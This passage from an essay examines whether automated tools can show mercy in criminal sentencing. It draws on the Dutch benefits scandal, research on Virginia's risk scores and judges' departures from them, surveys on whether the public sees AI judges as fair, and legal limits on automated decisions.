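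Parliament hadn't rewritten the statute in the meantime. If the judges were right in 2019, the statute had always allowed a proportionate result, and reaching it required equity rather than mercy. A machine trained on the court's earlier rulings would have kept applying the strict reading, as van Grunsven fears. But the human judges also kept applying it until around the time the affair became a national scandal.

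### Risk scores in Virginia

Risk scores are a different kind of automation, because they predict what a person will do and leave the decision to a judge. In July 2002, Virginia introduced a score to identify the least risky quarter of its nonviolent offenders, whom it wanted to keep out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), an earlier version of their 2024 article, describes how the score worked.

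The score applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that gave points for factors including the type of offense, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult added only nine. If the total fell below a cutoff, the worksheet recommended an alternative punishment such as probation, which the judge could refuse.

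If John had stolen enough for a felony charge, he might have been scored this way. His youth and unemployment would have counted against him on the worksheet, although a judge might well see them as reasons for leniency.

Youth can raise a defendant's risk score and also be a reason for leniency. The score tries to predict only whether someone will commit another crime, and young people are more likely to. But they are also more impulsive and more easily led, and many of them will grow out of crime, so people commonly think they deserve less punishment for the same act. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) warn that a judge who relies on a score without knowing how much of it comes from age may never get to balance these considerations. They attribute roughly 60% of one widely used commercial score for violent reoffending to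 age. A judge could decide to be lenient with a defendant because he is young, then see that he is "high risk" and change her mind, without realizing that she had counted his youth against him.

Even with a perfect prediction, she would need a view about what John deserves, and about how much danger the public should accept to spare him jail, before she could decide how severe to be. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly regard setting a cutoff as a choice about values, not a factual matter. When Virginia raised its cutoff by three points in 2004, some defendants who would have missed a recommendation for probation in June could get one in July, though they were no less dangerous.

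Judges took notice of the recommendations but often rejected them. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the score cutoff with those just above it, who should be alike in almost every other way. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment only 44% of the time, so in most cases where the score favored leniency, they were stricter than the recommendation.

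The judges were more lenient with young defendants than the score indicated. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail and prison. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article reports that their sentences were about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score.

Stevenson and Doleac considered whether judges were simply correcting bad predictions. They built their own risk score from a larger set of facts and found no sign that it explained when judges departed from the official one. They also tested their "mercy hypothesis", that judges respond to facts that arouse sympathy. Judges were more likely to spare defendants who were young, unemployed or female. Not all of this is mercy by Tasioulas's stricter definition, which excludes leniency that a young defendant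 deserves or that a mother gets only for her children's sake.

The same discretion also worked against Black defendants, who got sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, according to the appendix. Judges who can consider factors the worksheet leaves out, such as remorse, can also be influenced by race.

The score made sentences for young defendants somewhat harsher, but much less so than if judges had strictly followed its recommendations. Relative to older defendants, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences grew by about 12%. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increases were 15 points and roughly 50%. According to the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), doing so would also have meant less incarceration overall. So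 by departing from the recommendations, judges protected many young offenders but kept some older ones locked up who would otherwise have been released.

The public got no detectable benefit. The score didn't reduce the number of people in jail and prison, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason may be that judges declined to lock up young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Another is that the score predicted badly. In random pairs of one defendant who later committed another felony and one who didn't, it rated the reoffender as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' own score, which used many more facts, was right 59% of the time.

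Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced it. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some protection if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. The researchers' best guess is that this explains the fall, though they couldn't observe the judges' motives. If they're right, a score can make it safer for a judge to be lenient even though the score itself has no capacity for mercy.

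Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have generally had at most modest effects on judges. In the first randomized trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 pretrial release cases, judges who saw a risk assessment followed it about 70% of the time. They misjudged who would reoffend as often as judges who didn't see one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, which somewhat eases the worry that help from machines weakens human discretion. But nearly all the evidence is American and comes from simple scores. If a language model wrote three persuasive pages about John, his judge might find them much harder to ignore than a score.

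### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

Virginia's judges kept the final decision, but researchers have also asked the public how they would feel about a machine making it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which Americans rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or AI judge. People rated the proceedings before a human judge as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some conditions, people rated an AI judge with these features about as fair as a human judge without them.

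More surprisingly, they found that the gap seemed to come mostly from doubts about whether the machine would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly, and less from doubts about whether it could understand the litigant's point of view. If so, the public cares less than Pasquale does about being heard by someone who knows what prison or poverty feels like. Developers can also improve a machine's accuracy and thoroughness, but nobody knows how to give it a life that it could lose.

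Other experiments suggest that feeling matters more. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), reports nine studies, some of them about legal decisions. Participants disliked leaving moral decisions to machines even when the outcome was good, and those who disliked it more tended to believe that machines can't fully think or feel. They objected less when the machine only gave advice. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) reported two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones although they expected algorithms to be faster and cheaper. They trusted algorithms even less in emotionally complicated cases than in simple or only technically difficult ones.

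Few cases are more emotionally complicated than a plea for mercy, so these results suggest that people would be reluctant to let a machine hear one. The two sets of findings may also be compatible. Someone who says a machine wouldn't consider John's case thoroughly may mean that it would overlook his shame, which others would call a failure to understand him.

Not everyone prefers human decision-makers. Natali Helberger, Theo Araujo and Claes de Vreese (2020) asked 958 Dutch adults whether people or AI would decide more fairly, and more chose AI than people. The question was about automated decisions in general, not courts. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Lukas Langenbach (2023) tested several ways of dividing decisions between humans and machines, using examples such as school admissions and predictive policing. People rated decisions fairest when a machine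 made a prediction and a person remained heavily involved, and least fair when they were left entirely to a machine.

These studies all asked about fairness, trust or willingness to let machines decide, which are different from mercy. A person might consider an AI judge fair because it makes no exceptions, yet want a human judge when he needs an exception himself. To study mercy directly, researchers could tell every participant that John got community service instead of a month in jail because his family was hungry, and vary only whether a judge or a machine decided. They could then ask whether John had received mercy, whether the grocer had any complaint, and whether the next hungry thief should get the same sentence. They could also ask some participants to imagine being John, since people who answer as citizens risk nothing by insisting on a human judge, while a defendant might prefer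 whichever judge was more likely to keep him out of jail.

Public acceptance bears on whether a court should use machines. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that the public despises will work badly even if its sentences are right. Acceptance matters more directly to Susienka, who wants the public to decide by open debate which decisions to reserve for people. It may also matter to mercy. If punishment is a way of telling a wrongdoer that he did wrong, as Tasioulas thinks, then sparing him also communicates something. If a machine spares John, he may learn only that his score was low. In that case he would still stay out of jail, but he wouldn't learn that anyone cared what happened to him.

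But no survey can show that a machine understands John's need or cares about him. People can be wrong about this in both directions, because a warm voice may win their trust when a better judge with a flat voice would not. Public acceptance also doesn't show that a practice is right. Dutch politicians took a harder line on benefits after news broke in 2013 that gangs had used Bulgarian residents to defraud the system, and many people supported this at the time. Opinion turned when people learned what had happened to the parents.

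### What the law requires

Most legal systems that have addressed automated decisions provide for human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions, such as where a law permits them with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act classes tools that help judges apply the law as high-risk and will require human oversight of them once the relevant duties take effect. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps a right to human intervention. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score but not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or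 how severe the sentence is. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place.

No national court system appears to let AI sentence offenders by itself. Newspapers reported in 2019 that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims, but its justice ministry later denied this. Arbitration has gone further, because the parties can agree on who decides. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its draft and issues the award. Some private companies offer AI arbitrators with less supervision, though a winner whose opponent won't pay still has to ask a court to enforce the award.

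A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer can't do much. The Dutch officials who checked the high-scoring applications didn't know what had made an application look suspicious, and the rule they had to apply left them no lenient option. The Royal Commission in Australia recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to challenge decisions, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms.

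German administrative law lets an authority leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A machine could charge a fee from a fixed table, but it couldn't decide whether to waive the fee for a man who has lost his job. Machines therefore handle only cases in which a human official couldn't show mercy either. But a legislature eager to automate might remove the discretion first, and the Dutch allowance shows that it can take a long time to find out that people needed it.
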